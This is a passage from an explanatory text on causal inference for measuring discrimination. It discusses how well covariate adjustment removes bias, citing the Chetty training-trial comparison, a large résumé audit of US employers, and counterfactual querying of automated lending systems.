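| Grouping by a score from sex, age, marital status and race only | 4.84 | 8.77 |

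The researchers had measured many likely reasons for the students' choices, such as mathematics anxiety and a preference for literature. With these covariates, regression, weighting and grouping removed 66% to 96% of the bias. With only the four convenient covariates, grouping removed 17% for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. Those four were well balanced after the adjustment, so an analyst who had only them would not have known that so much bias remained.

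The experiment is too small to rank the estimators, since most of the standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.7 points and the original bias was barely distinguishable from chance. Its conditions were also unusually favorable to the adjustments. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, almost nobody dropped out, and the researchers had planned in advance to measure what drove the choice, which lenders rarely do when they collect their data.

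### Thirty-seven training experiments

Chetty and colleagues had far more data. They linked 37 randomized trials of US training and employment programs to the tax records of the whole adult population. For each trial, they predicted what the participants would have earned without the program, using only people outside the experiment, and compared this prediction with the average earnings of the randomized control group. The typical difference was $2,333 a year. Subtracting the part due to sampling error leaves a typical bias of

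√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

where $1,366 and $795 are the typical sampling errors of the control group's average and of the prediction.

The next table gives the typical bias for two methods and two sets of covariates. The basic set resembles LaLonde's. The full set adds five years of work history, industry and details of the person's neighborhood.

| Method | Basic covariates | Full covariates |
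|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Double machine learning | $3,279 | $1,717 |

Better covariates helped both methods, especially the flexible one. With the full set, the typical bias was $1,900 for a machine learning outcome model alone and $2,611 for weighting alone, so the doubly robust correction added little to regression. The choice of covariates mattered much more than any of these choices, since the bias was $10,603 with demographics alone.

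Chetty and colleagues still found strong evidence that their estimates were biased. They argue that a decision maker should care about the size of the bias, which was small compared with the variation in true effects across programs (a standard deviation of $5,699). With typical sample sizes, the total error of their estimates was $2,073, about the same as the experiments' sampling error of $2,126. Most of the bias came from welfare-to-work and subsidized job programs, and without these the estimated bias was zero.

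This seems a more useful standard than asking whether ignorability holds exactly, because it almost never does. But the figure of $1,717 applies only to similar programs. Chetty and colleagues cite a study of Facebook advertising in which the same kind of estimator was badly biased because the researchers lacked the bidding data that determined who saw each ad. An analyst would need experiments on loan decisions to know the typical bias in estimates of their effects.

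### Fictitious applicants

A résumé experiment is the natural benchmark for the effect of perceived race. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US employers and randomized the applicants' characteristics. Compared with distinctively white names, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The standard deviation of this gap across employers was 1.9 percentage points.

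The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but it varied across employers with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favored men and others favored women. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* also reports that the experiment found no significant differences for applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club or gender-neutral pronouns.

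Suppose an analyst had these employers' files on real applicants instead. Like the prosecutor's files, these would have to contain everything that recruiters saw and that differed by race. With an effect this small, even a modest omission would matter. If 15% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants had a referral from an employee, and a referral raised the chance of contact by 21 points, omitted referrals alone would produce a gap of 2.1 points. The spread between employers would be even harder to estimate, because the hidden bias could differ from one employer to the next.

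On the other hand, real applicants' files could include offers, pay and promotions, while the experiment measured only the first contact because fictitious applicants can't attend interviews. The files would also show differences in qualifications between groups, differences that the experiment removed by design. Neither source covers people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Similar experiments are possible for other decisions. Gaebler and colleagues cite one study that hid race in the police narratives prosecutors used to make real charging decisions, and another that asked prosecutors about hypothetical cases in which the suspect's race varied. Neither study changed the stated race in a real case, but both suggest that such an experiment is feasible.

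### Querying an automated system

Automated decision systems are easier to test than recruiters. As with a language model's prompt, an analyst with access can submit the same file twice with one input changed, and so observe both potential outcomes for the same applicant. No hidden confounder can bias the comparison. (If the system's output is partly random, the analyst has to repeat each query and compare averages.)

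Switching an input to an automated system measures only that input's direct effect on the output. If the lender with groups s+ and s− had used an automated system that took group membership as an input, switching group membership for every s− applicant would give the natural direct effect of 0.14, but not the total effect of 0.26.

If the system doesn't take race as an input, a query can't change race directly, but the system may still rely on a proxy such as a zip code. Changing the zip code measures the effect of the zip code, and attributing that effect to race requires a causal graph. If a loan officer can overrule the system, querying the system also leaves out the officer's decisions.

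Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, propose randomizing the decision itself, such as who sees an advertisement, to estimate how it affects people in each group. This doesn't require access to the algorithm's code. Where random decisions would be too dangerous, as in medicine, they suggest switching at random between two algorithms that experts have already vetted. For a lender, such an experiment would measure how a loan affects applicants of each race, not how an applicant's race affects her chance of getting one.
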